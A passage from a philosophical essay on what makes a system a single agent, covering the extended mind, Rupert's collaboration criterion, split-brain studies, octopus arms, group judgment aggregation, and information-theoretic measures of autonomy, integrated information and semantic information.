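Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that something outside the skull can be part of a person's thinking. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, not only to put it in place. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds on the screen, including 200 to select the button, but about 1,000 milliseconds to imagine. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates images as fast as the button does. We would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

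Clark and Chalmers's main example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga. In their view, if he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have believed that instead, even if everything inside his head were the same.

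Not every written record becomes a belief in this way. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads.
- He consciously accepted each entry at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are unsure about the last of these, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. The other conditions come in degrees, so a diary that someone consults only occasionally is a doubtful case. An unusually dependable spouse could qualify. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and whose wife Nell recognised people for him in crowded hotel lobbies.

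Most of the obvious differences between Otto's notebook and Inga's memory matter little. Somebody could steal the notebook, but drink or surgery could also damage Inga's memory. Each is sometimes unavailable, since Otto can't read in the dark and Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep. Otto can take in only a little information at a time from a page, but a person whose memory worked slowly would still have beliefs. Otto also has to look at his notebook, whereas Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply that looking counts as perceiving something outside the system only if we have already decided that the notebook is outside it.

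A more serious difference is that beliefs normally adjust to one another and notebook entries do not, as the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argued in 2008. Suppose page 3 of Otto's notebook says the museum closes on Tuesdays, and page 40 says he is meeting a friend there next Tuesday. Otto won't notice the conflict until he reads both pages. Inga might also miss it, but when her friend proposes Tuesday, she may remember the closing day without trying to. An electronic notebook that compared its entries and alerted Otto to conflicts would largely meet this objection, while an implant that only stored sentences would not, so the objection does not depend on the notebook being outside Otto's body.

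Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, the clerk's filing cabinet understands nothing, just as Otto's notebook doesn't. At most, the cabinet could become part of a larger system that does understand. A clerk who opens a drawer twice a year, and checks its contents before relying on them, is much less closely connected to the cabinet than Otto is to his notebook.

### Mechanisms that work together

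In *What Is a Cognitive System?*, Rupert (2019) argues against the extended mind on grounds of simplicity. Psychologists get consistent results by studying individual people while changing the materials in front of them, which would be hard to explain without a stable system inside the skin. Given that system, we can explain the role of notebooks and Scrabble tiles by treating them as things it uses. Adding a larger system made up of the person and the tiles would explain nothing more.

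That commits Rupert to saying what makes the inner system a single system, and he accepts that the answer might turn out to fit a larger one. His proposal is that a cognitive system consists of persisting mechanisms that contribute together, in many overlapping combinations, to many kinds of intelligent behaviour. He states it as a procedure, although nobody could carry it out in full:

1. List every mechanism that has made a distinctive contribution to any of the subject's intelligent behaviour.
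2. For each kind of behaviour, take every pair of groups of mechanisms, *A* and *B*, that have no members in common. Find P(*A* | *B*), the probability that all of *A* contributes given that all of *B* does.
3. Rank these probabilities and look for a natural gap between the high ones and the low ones.
4. Count how many times each mechanism appears above the gap.
5. Rank the mechanisms by this count and look for another gap. Those above it make up the cognitive system.

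Rupert illustrates this with someone who walks around without bumping into things. He considers four mechanisms: one that detects edges, one that works out distance from the difference between the two eyes' images, one that works out shape from shading, and one that controls movement. Each mechanism can be in *A*, in *B* or in neither, which gives 3⁴ = 81 arrangements. Removing those in which *A* or *B* is empty leaves 50, each with its own probability. With *n* mechanisms the number is 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1, so twenty mechanisms would give about 3.5 billion probabilities for each kind of behaviour.

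Whenever the shading mechanism helps someone avoid an obstacle, the edge detector almost certainly does too, so P(edges | shading) is close to 1. P(shading | movement control) is lower, because people can cross a familiar room in the dark. All four mechanisms still appear in many groupings with high probabilities. A pocket calculator has high probabilities only for arithmetic, so it will probably fall below the second gap. Rupert allows that a phone could qualify if its owner relied on it for enough different things. Otto's notebook might also qualify, since he uses it in many different contexts.

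Colin Klein tested the proposal with the case of light, which contributes to everything we do by sight. Rupert replies that light is not a mechanism, and that no particular photon contributes more than once. Felipe De Brigard pointed out that as people age, some tasks shift from areas at the back of the brain to areas nearer the front, so a record of past contributions may be out of date. Suppose a mechanism *m* regularly works with twelve others on some task. If we count only pairs, *m* appears 24 times above the gap, because each pair gives two probabilities. If *m* then falls out of use while the others carry on, P(*m* | partner) drops towards zero, but P(partner | *m*) stays high because it depends only on the occasions when *m* was active. The count for *m* therefore falls only to 12. Rupert amends the criterion to consider what each mechanism *would* contribute if the subject faced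 the task now, so the count falls to zero if *m* can no longer contribute.

Andy Clark worried instead that if the mind consists of largely separate modules that rarely interact, a criterion based on collaboration would seem to break it into several minds. Rupert answers that his criterion doesn't require mechanisms to interact. Two mechanisms may contribute to the same behaviour because of some common cause, just as two people may regularly give to the same charity without having met.

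This reply allows for modular minds, but it means that Rupert's criterion doesn't require the kind of dependence that answered the sceptic. The probabilities show which mechanisms regularly contribute to the same behaviour, but not whether any of them uses another's information. Rupert's main reason for the proposal is that flexible behaviour comes from many units that can cooperate in different combinations. That is plausible, but something has to bring the right units together for each task, and it could hardly do so without information about the task and about what the units can do.

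### Divided brains

Surgeons come close to testing this directly when they cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to relieve severe epilepsy. The patients seemed so ordinary afterwards that the neuroscientist Roger Sperry wondered what the fibres were for. *A little history goes a long way* describes how he investigated this in cats and monkeys. He cut both the corpus callosum and the crossing between the optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals to only one half of the brain. After the animals had learned a task with one eye covered, Sperry covered the other eye instead, and they behaved as if they had never seen the task before.

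In people, surgeons leave the optic nerves intact. When a patient looks straight ahead, each half of the brain receives visual information from the opposite side. The right half mainly controls the left hand, and in most people the left half controls speech. Experimenters flash pictures to one side so briefly that the eyes have no time to move. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews the results. When a picture appeared on the left, patients typically said that they had seen nothing, yet picked out the correct object with the left hand. One patient, known as Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on the left, and could not explain why.

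In another experiment, Joe saw a digit on the left and had to name it. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down for higher or lower until he got it right. It looks as if one half of his brain knew the digit and guided the other's guesses. De Haan and colleagues also mention the possibility that he knew the digit all along and the game helped him find the word.

Other results fit the picture of two separate systems less well. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported tests on two patients who, like most others, could not compare pictures across the midline. These patients could still report that something had appeared, and where, anywhere in view, equally well with either hand or in speech. If each half of the brain controlled only its own responses, they should have been able to report things on the left only with the left hand. De Haan and colleagues describe a further result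 from this work, which showed that one patient's perception was divided although his control of his responses was not. He matched pictures to other pictures better when they appeared on the left, and to words better when they appeared on the right, whichever way he responded.

The remaining unity has several possible explanations, and more than one may be true. Deeper connections between the two halves of the brain survive the operation. Each half also has some control over the upper arm on its own side. And patients may have learned to cue themselves, for example with a slight eye movement that one half makes and the other detects. Such a cue can't carry much information. One yes-or-no signal can distinguish between two known pictures, but identifying one picture in a thousand takes about ten. This limit would fit the finding that information about an object's location passes between the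 halves more easily than information about its identity, though it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

*Visual integration across fixation*, a later study of a patient called DDC, suggests that speed is part of the difference. DDC was very poor at matching two shapes on opposite sides, though he was confident he was doing well. When the task forced him to work one step at a time, he could combine the information. The study proposes that people normally have a fast, automatic route through the corpus callosum and a slower, deliberate one that the operation leaves intact.

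De Haan and colleagues agree that the evidence does not yet show whether such a patient has one consciousness or two. The evidence about action is clearer. After the largest connection in the brain is cut, the patient can no longer make some comparisons but can still shop, talk and cross a road as one person. This is easier in everyday life than in the laboratory, because people move their eyes and both halves of the brain soon see the same things. How much connection an individual needs therefore depends on the task. A few signals may be enough to coordinate two hands, but judging at a glance whether two shapes match takes a much richer connection.

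### Arms with their own nerve cells

An octopus has a loosely connected nervous system. It has about 500 million nerve cells, and well over half of them are in its arms. To reach for something, it sends a bend along an arm from the base towards the tip. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between arm and brain, then stimulated the arm electrically or by touching its skin. The arm extended almost as it does in an intact octopus. The detailed instructions for the movement must therefore be in the arm, and the brain need only start the movement and set its direction.

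If that were all, an octopus might be less like a dog than like the sea urchin, whose legs move the animal. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues tested this in 2011 with a transparent maze. The octopus had to push one arm up through a tube and into one of three compartments, and a visual marker showed which one held food. Part of the route was out of the water, so the arm could not just follow the taste of the food. Nearly all the octopuses learned to reach the right compartment, though most needed many attempts. They must have used what they saw to direct the arm.

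The two experiments are compatible because an arm can manage the details of a movement by itself while the animal's vision and appetite determine where the arm goes. A link needs to carry little information when the part at the other end can handle the details itself. The brain, for example, doesn't have to specify the position of every sucker.

The arms also avoid grabbing one another, which one might expect to require central control. In 2014 Nir Nesher and colleagues found that the suckers of an amputated arm, which can stay active for an hour, would not grip octopus skin but would grip an arm without its skin. Something in the skin seems to stop them, so the arms stay out of each other's way without exchanging information about where each one is. Good coordination therefore doesn't always show that parts are integrated. Live octopuses sometimes did seize amputated arms, which suggests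 that the brain can override the suckers' response.

### Groups that make judgments

If an octopus can be one agent despite its semi-independent arms, perhaps a group of people can be one too. Rupert describes a proposal by Edwin Hutchins, who studied naval crews. Hutchins placed the boundary of a cognitive system where the density of interaction drops sharply. The people and instruments involved in steering a ship interact far more with each other than with anyone on shore, so together they may form one system.

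A group whose members interact closely can still reach inconsistent judgments. Christian List and Philip Pettit explain why in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose three members of a mountain rescue team vote on whether a missing walker is on the north face (*p*) and whether the north face is safe to search tonight (*q*). They have agreed to search it tonight only if both are true.

| Member | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
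|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cal | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority accepts that the walker is on the north face, accepts that it is safe to search, and denies that both are true. The team could get this result even after a long discussion. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on questions like these if it allows each member any consistent set of views, gives every member equal weight and settles every proposition by the same rule.

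The team can avoid the contradiction by voting only on *p* and *q* and deriving the rest. It then searches the north face, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Or the members can take a trial vote, notice the conflict and decide together which judgment to give up. Either way, the team's judgment on one question has to depend on its judgments on others, not only on what the members think about that question. List and Pettit conclude that such a group can be an agent with attitudes of its own.

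Ana, Ben and Cal still do all the thinking, as a horizontal reductionist would say, and in the trial vote they also do the noticing. But no member's opinion by itself explains why the team searches the north face, since Ben and Cal both oppose it. The Martian puppeteer takes its memories and plans along when its shift ends, whereas the team keeps its records, commitments and rule for deciding if Dee replaces Ben. This gives some reason to treat the judgments as the team's own, although a team that never referred back to its past judgments would have a much weaker claim. The same considerations apply to networks of software agents.

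### Agents with conflicting aims

List and Pettit require a group to be consistent, and many philosophers require something similar of a person. Michael Bratman, for example, holds that people unify their lives through long-term policies about what to treat as a reason and how much weight to give it. Someone might have a policy of never letting money influence a choice of friends. Bratman says a decision is fully the person's own when such policies govern it and are compatible with each other.

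Millgram's *Segmented Agency* (2013) challenges the assumption that agents are, or should be, unified in this way. Children copy their policies from parents, friends and television, so there is no reason to expect the policies to agree. And someone whose attitudes never conflicted might have no way to grow up. Millgram's main argument is that people specialise in one way of life and then sometimes have to abandon it for another. He describes a Jewish philosopher in Germany in the 1930s whose policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours and to keep politics out of career decisions. These policies made sense in the university he knew. As the persecution grows, his supervisor tells him that things are bound to improve, and all three policies now count against leaving.

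Nobody can have a policy for what they could not anticipate, so people must have some other way to deal with it. Millgram therefore expects human lives to come in segments, each with its own standards, and thinks that theories based on plans and policies are at best half of a theory of agency. He thinks philosophers have overlooked this because they compare the unified agent only with a fragmented one who can't hold a life together.

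Millgram is persuasive about consistency over a lifetime, but his example also depends on connection. The philosopher can discover that his policies are failing only if what he sees in the street can affect his career plans. If neither influenced the other, he would have no conflict to resolve. Similarly, the hunger and caution of the fox by the henhouse conflict only because both affect whether it goes in. An agent's aims need not agree, but they must be able to compete for control of what it does, and a new discovery must be able to affect the outcome.

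### The divided and integrated rovers

The horizontal reductionist is right about the divided rover, since its wheel controller completely explains why it turned away from the rock. The rover's parts can affect one another, as when the wheels carry it into a shadow, the thermometer cools and the heater comes on. But the heater would have done the same if a cloud had passed over, because it responds to the cold and uses no information from the wheel controller. By contrast, a split-brain patient who picks up a cue from his own eye movement learns something about what the other half of his brain has seen.

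Rupert's probabilities don't capture this difference. If all three controllers run on every drive, all twelve probabilities for driving are close to 1, and the measure groups the controllers together. The problem remains even if, as Rupert could object, three fixed routines are not intelligent behaviour and his criterion applies only to subjects with a wide repertoire. Engineers could add fifty more isolated controllers, one for each kind of job, and have a clock start them all every morning. The rover would do many more things and the probabilities would still be high, but no part would use what another had detected. Contributing often to the same behaviour is therefore not enough if the parts exchange no information.

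We can identify what each link in the integrated rover does by cutting it. Without the link from the camera to the map, the rover would find rocks only by hitting them, like the divided rover, but it could still weigh the cold against the photograph. Without the thermometer, it would still steer well but might freeze overnight. If the circuit that steadies each wheel never reported to the program, the rover would choose whether to stop for the night just as well. The program is still the most important part in that choice, much as a dog's brain matters more than its tail when the dog heads for the shade. But without the other parts the program would have nothing to compare, and it compares the condition and prospects of the whole vehicle.

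The links also need different speeds. At four centimetres a second, the rover reaches a rock two metres away in fifty seconds, so the camera's data has to arrive well before then. A temperature reading every ten minutes is enough for deciding whether to stop for the night. Suppose engineers moved the map to a spacecraft in orbit. If the rover could consult it at any moment, the map would serve the rover roughly as Otto's notebook serves him. If the spacecraft passed overhead only twice a day, the map could still help the rover choose the next day's route, but not avoid the rock.

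## Attempts at a mathematical definition

Sloman left open how many links a system's parts need and how strong the links must be. Several researchers have tried to replace such judgements with numbers or exact definitions. Their progress is easiest to see when compared with a list of conditions in ordinary words.

### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, complain that most definitions of an agent rely on words such as "goal" and "action" without explaining them. They require three things of an agent:

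- *Individuality.* The system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them.
- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system must be an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings.
- *Normativity.* The system must regulate its activity by norms that come from within it, so that it can fail by its own standard. A planet cannot fail to follow its orbit.

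A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual and the warmth is good for it, but the mother does the warming. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they do not follow any norm of the person's.

The second condition is the hardest to pin down. We might say that the agent is whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Or we might look for statistical signs that changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings. But a man diving off a cliff and a man falling off it differ physically for only a split second, and gravity dominates after that. Barandiaran and his co-authors therefore require only that the agent sometimes *modulates* the interaction. With *S* for the state of the system and *E* for the state of its surroundings,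 they write:

dS/dt = F(S, E)
dE/dt = G(S, E)
Δp = H(S)

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. In the third, the system changes a condition *p* of their interaction, such as whether the diver's feet are on the rock. This equation applies only at certain times, because the diver cannot change *p* once he is in the air.

Barandiaran and colleagues then describe a network of processes that would meet all three conditions. Each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down alone. The network is an agent if it adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help keep it going. Living cells are the clearest case, but they allow that habits or patterns of brain activity might form such networks too. The integrated rover has a trace of this organisation, since its battery powers the heater and the heater keeps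 the battery from freezing. However, Barandiaran and colleagues deny that a subsystem with its own fixed norm can regulate the network, because it would act on the rest as an outside constraint. This counts against the rover's program, since engineers set its weights before launch.

This definition is formally exact, but it doesn't include a way to measure how asymmetrical an interaction is or how much a norm matters. Other researchers have developed separate measures relevant to each condition.

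### How far a system determines its own next state

Most of these measures use *mutual information*, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If H is Shannon's entropy, the mutual information between X and Y is

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. Take the camera unit whose signals have an entropy of 0.54 bits. If they always match the ground, the mutual information between signal and ground is also 0.54 bits. If the camera breaks and the signals become random, it falls to zero. Swapping the words "clear" and "blocked" does not affect it, so it measures correlation and not meaning.

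*Conditional* mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the information Y adds about X for someone who already knows Z. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues used it in *Autonomy* (2008) to propose a measure of how far a system determines itself. Their measure is how much the system's present state adds to a prediction of its next state, given the history of its surroundings. If that history fully explains the next state, the system's autonomy is zero.

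For example, take a device with a single bit of memory. Let S be its present state, E its input and S′ its next state, where S and E are independent tosses of a fair coin. Then I(S′;S|E) measures self-determination, and I(S′;E|S) measures sensitivity to the input.

| Device | Next state | Self-determination (bits) | Sensitivity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppet | Same as the input | 0 | 1 |
| Toggle | Opposite of the present state | 1 | 0 |
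| Parity circuit | 1 if state and input differ, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |

Anyone who knows the puppet's input can predict its next state without knowing its present one. The toggle flips at every step regardless of input, so its next state depends only on its present state. A system can therefore have either self-determination or sensitivity without any of the other, but one that acts on information of its own seems to need some of both. The remotely operated rover is close to the puppet, and a clock is close to the toggle.

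The parity circuit has both properties to the greatest degree possible for a one-bit device. If we know only its input or only its present state, its next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but we can predict it with certainty if we know both. Yet the circuit only tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. It has no options to compare, and no outcome is better for it than another, so having both properties is not enough for agency.

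The circuit's two scores also add up to 2 bits, although its next state contains only one. This happens because the current state and the input predict the next state completely when taken together, but neither helps predict it alone. Bertschinger and colleagues call such interactions synergetic and acknowledge that they are a problem for their measure, since we cannot attribute the result to either the system or its surroundings alone.

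They also discuss systems that affect their own surroundings. Suppose a toggle controls a lamp, which is on whenever the toggle's state is 0. Someone who knows whether the lamp is on can work out the toggle's state and predict its next one, so the measure is zero even though the toggle controls the lamp. For a system with full control over its surroundings, they therefore recommend ignoring the surroundings and using the plain mutual information between S and S′, which is 1 bit here.

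But suppose a lamp blinks on and off by itself and a puppet copies it one step later. The puppet's state will also alternate, and the lamp will again be on whenever that state is 0. A complete record of the puppet and its lamp would look exactly like a record of the toggle and its lamp, so no measure that uses only the record can distinguish them. We can tell them apart by holding the lamp on, because the toggle will continue to flip and the puppet will stop. Bertschinger and his colleagues define a causal version of their measure to make this distinction, and using it requires knowing how the parts interact.

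Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, reviews many such measures and points out that values taken from observed behaviour depend on the task and surroundings during observation, not only on the system itself. She also describes Bertschinger and Eckehard Olbrich's measure of the flow of information into a system, which is the same as sensitivity in the table. If the flow is zero, the system is "informationally closed". The puppet with the blinking lamp has a flow of zero because its own state already predicts the lamp's, so this measure cannot detect a completely predictable puppeteer.

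*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* applies these measures to reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn from rewards. It reports that the values matched an intuitive understanding of autonomy in several simulated environments. That is encouraging, but the measure is more likely to fail on a filing cabinet than on a program that learns. If the drawers hold a million bits of text that nobody could work out from the rest of the office, today's contents predict tomorrow's almost perfectly. Information about the rest of the office barely improves the prediction, so the cabinet's self-determination comes out at about a million bits.

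The measure therefore captures persistence as well as activity. To use it, an analyst has to choose the boundary of the system, the variables that describe it, the length of a time step and how much of the past to include.

### Integrated information

The filing cabinet's score is large because each page preserves itself, even though no page affects another. *Integrated information* excludes this kind of case by measuring what a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. It comes from a theory of consciousness, but one can use the measure without accepting the theory.

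A simplified version of the calculation needs only two one-bit cells. Suppose the cells swap their contents at every step. Anyone who knows both present states can predict both next states, which is 2 bits of information. If we cut the connections and predict each cell's next state from its own present state alone, we can predict nothing, because each cell was about to receive the other's bit. The cut therefore loses 2 bits. If the cells are instead two separate toggles, each predictable from its own present state, the cut loses nothing, and the same is true of two pages in a drawer.

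To calculate the full measure, Φ, the analyst works out what would happen if the system were set to each of its possible states, rather than observing what it does. The analyst then compares the intact system with the system after the division that makes the least difference. A system whose parts are easy to separate therefore gets a low value, even if some of those parts are tightly connected inside.

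A system can have a high value without using information about anything. The swapping cells pass two bits back and forth for ever, and those bits need not correspond to anything outside the cells. Engineers could connect the divided rover's three controllers with a ring of such cells that no controller ever read. The ring would be integrated, but the rover would still not detect rocks until it hit them.

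A system with a Φ of zero can still use information. In a feed-forward network, signals travel only one way, from sensors to motors. Its Φ is always zero, because integrated information theory requires every part of a whole to affect the rest and be affected by it. Albantakis studied simple simulated agents whose small networks evolved to navigate. Such evolution can produce successful networks both with and without loops. Φ can therefore differ between two systems that do the same task, because it depends on their wiring. This is a merit if Block was right that two systems can behave alike while only one of them thinks, but both systems may still be using information.

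Integrated information theory offers a way to find a system's boundary by searching for the group of parts with the largest Φ. In Albantakis's agents, this group can include only the units between the sensors and the motors, since only these have loops. If we treated a rover the same way, its camera and wheels would fall outside the boundary. That may be acceptable for a theory of where experience occurs, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to know what the whole rover does. Before searching, the analyst also has to decide what counts as a single part and how long a step lasts.

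### Information that keeps a system going

None of the measures so far depends on whether things turn out well or badly for the system. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) try to provide one that does. They define semantic information as the information about a system's surroundings that is causally necessary for the system to maintain its own existence.

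One test of whether a system has information it needs is to scramble the match between the system and its surroundings and see whether it lasts less well. Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where. If we moved these birds to random forests, their memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more birds would die within a year. By this test, the birds have information they need, but rocks and hurricanes don't. If we moved rocks from field to field, they would crumble no faster. A hurricane needs a steady supply of energy from warm water, but it would last about as long over any similar stretch of warm ocean.

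To calculate this, an analyst chooses a length of time and a *viability function*, a number V for how far the system still exists at the end. The value of the information is

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy for V because a living thing has to stay within a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take.

Scrambling all of a creature's information about its surroundings would not show which information mattered. A creature might have 1,001 bits of such information, of which one bit gives the location of its food and the other 1,000 make no difference to its survival. The definition therefore uses the most thorough scrambling that leaves the creature just as viable as before. The information that remains is the semantic information.

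They demonstrate the method with a simulated creature that starts in the middle of a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the creature knows exactly where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits of information. But the creature can eat anything within one place of itself, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places. Those possibilities have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which gives about 1.37 bits. So about 60% of the creature's information is semantic.

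A system can also have information that harms it. A mutant bacterium that sensed the direction of food and swam the other way would do better with its information scrambled, so ΔV would be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count this as misrepresentation. Their definition covers creatures that generally respond wrongly, but it misses isolated errors, such as when a reflection fools a trained rat once, because the rat's information still has a positive value overall.

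Their definition deals well with the filing cabinet. Swapping the contents of cabinets in different offices would not make the cabinets fall apart any sooner, so a million bits of self-determination would contain no semantic information. The definition also ignores history, so two rovers with the same memory in the same surroundings would have the same semantic information, even if only one had ever slipped on sand. Ignoring history agrees with Sloman's view and conflicts with Dretske's.

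But suppose that the tax office scraps any cabinet whose files do not match its local taxpayers. Each cabinet's survival would then depend on its contents, so it would have semantic information even though the clerks still did all the reading. The remotely operated rover is a less contrived example of the same difficulty. If we draw the boundary around the vehicle, the people on Earth are part of its surroundings. Their commands carry information about rocks and cold nights, and if we scrambled those commands, the rover would soon be wrecked. It needs the information as much as the integrated rover does, and the measure does not depend on who works out what the information means.

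Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system may be an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. The operated rover casts doubt on this. Their measure is better for judging whether information is useful to a system than whether the system does its own assessing and deciding.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert stress that the scientist chooses the viability function, though they hope that researchers can eventually derive it from the system's own dynamics. They admit that a system can have low entropy without being able to maintain itself. A rover that has frozen solid in a known position, for example, is in a very predictable state. We could instead use the probability that the rover still works, but then somebody has to define what counts as working. Any definition of survival also leaves out the photograph of the outcrop, since the rover might survive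 longest by never going near the outcrop.

### Agents as the best explanation of behaviour

Another approach is to look at what a system does and find the kind of description that fits it. Dennett distinguished between explaining a thing by its mechanism, as we do with planets, and explaining it by beliefs and goals, as we do with animals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this distinction into a calculation. It describes a *device* by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to work out how likely a system is to be an agent rather than a device.

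For example, suppose an object on a grid makes six moves, all straight towards a lamp. A device that moved at random in four directions would make those moves with probability (1/4)⁶, or about 0.00024. An agent that headed for the lamp nine times out of ten would make them with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The moves are therefore about 2,200 times as likely if the object is such an agent. Someone who started with odds of a thousand to one against its being an agent should now think it about 69% likely to be one.

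However, a device that always moves east fits six moves towards a lamp in the east even better. The object would have to start from several different squares to rule out that description. Even then, a device that follows a list with an instruction for every square could match its behaviour, though an analyst who gives longer lists a lower initial probability will favour the agent. So the result depends on which devices and goals the analyst considers, and on how plausible each seems at the start. Orseau and colleagues accept this, since they call the probability subjective and their definition relative. Because the definition uses only behaviour, an object that worked by such a list would get the same probability of being an agent as one that compared routes.

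*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their *policy*, their rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat would not adapt if an electrician connected it to a cooler instead of a boiler. When the room got cold, it would turn on the cooler and leave it on as the room got colder. By contrast, a rat will soon stop pressing a bar that starts to deliver shocks.

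This definition separates the thermostat from the rat better than a count of bits does, and it comes close to Dretske's reason for distinguishing them. But the result also depends on how long the system has to adapt and who may do the adapting. If the thermostat's maker had known that it would control a cooler instead of a heater, they would have reversed the wiring. The thermostat therefore fails the test alone but passes if its maker counts as part of the system. To apply the definition, an analyst needs a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which, and has to decide whether to include the maker.

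*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this definition to define "functional agency" for AI systems. Among other things, a system must be able to choose actions towards a given objective and represent how actions lead to outcomes. The integrated rover does both when it compares routes. But the objective can come from anywhere, so functional agency doesn't include the third condition in *Defining Agency*, that the norms come from within. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) also allows an agent any goals in its working definition, and describes the result as very weak.

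### Where the system ends

Most of these calculations take the system's boundary as given, and changing the boundary can reverse the result. In the pair of cells that swap their contents, each cell's next state depends only on the other cell, so a cell considered alone has a self-determination of zero and a sensitivity of 1 bit. Considered together, the two cells completely determine their next state and need no input.

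*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) tries to discover the boundaries of individuals instead of assuming them. In its thought experiment, visitors to another planet want to identify the individuals there without knowing what life on that planet looks like. They would take many measurements over time, group them in different ways, and keep the groupings that carry information from their past into their future. Individuality would come in degrees, and one individual could contain others, as an ant colony contains ants. *Hybrid Life* (2022) summarizes this line of work as treating a candidate system as more of an agent the better its past predicts its future. This can be measured using the system's past alone, or as how much that past improves on a prediction made from its surroundings.

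Those are the two versions of the autonomy measure again, and neither is enough to locate a boundary. Adding something to a system never lowers its score on either version, provided that the next state depends only on the present one. The larger system's present includes everything in the smaller system that helps predict the smaller system's future, and its future includes that future too. A rover scores at least as high with the dust around it as without, and higher still with the rest of Mars. The visitors would need another rule for when to stop adding parts, such as stopping at a sudden gap like the one Rupert looks for in his ranking.

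Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the boundary and length of time that maximize semantic information. That avoids the problem of the dust, which adds nothing the rover needs. But they also describe an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetic's blood sugar and delivers insulin. If the boundary encloses only the person, the surroundings monitor the system and keep it alive. If it also encloses the device, the same signals become part of how the system maintains itself. A doctor might have good reasons to use either boundary, regardless of which gives more semantic information.

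Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. They start from a version of the conditions in *Defining Agency*, with adaptivity as a separate fourth condition, and argue that each depends on a choice:

- *The boundary.* We can count a stick as part of the person who holds it or as part of the surroundings. We can likewise draw the line around the whole of a learning program's neural network or only its last few layers.
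- *The source of action.* Kenton and his colleagues say themselves that their result is relative to "a choice of variables that appear in our causal model".
- *The goal.* A broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees may have the goal of setting rooms to 20 degrees. Even a goal that values all outcomes equally is consistent with any behaviour.
- *What counts as adapting.* A fixed rule for responding to inputs gives different outputs for different inputs, so we can call it adaptive because its outputs change or not adaptive because the rule doesn't.

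The last choice affects Block's robot. If its steering were reversed, it would soon drive well again, because its programmers anticipated that too. Its current way of steering would have changed but its table would not have, so it passes the test of Kenton and his colleagues only if we call its current way of steering, rather than the table, its policy.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave an exact definition of a frame and a proof of their claim to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame. One option they mention, from Dennett, is to prefer whichever description is most useful for prediction and explanation.

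*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency depend on perspective, so that it could no longer be an objective feature of the system. It proposes instead to classify systems by how they process information, using three ordered classes that each include those below, with genuine agency arising only in systems capable of the highest. However, the classification starts with a mechanism that brings *external* information into the system's internal states, so the boundary between the system and its surroundings must already be defined.

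The objection also depends on a hasty inference from "relative" to "not objective". A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but neither is a matter of opinion. Similarly, once we specify whether the system is one of the swapping cells or both, the number of bits doesn't depend on anyone's perspective. But Abel and his colleagues have no rule for converting one bit count into the other, as there is for the two speeds.

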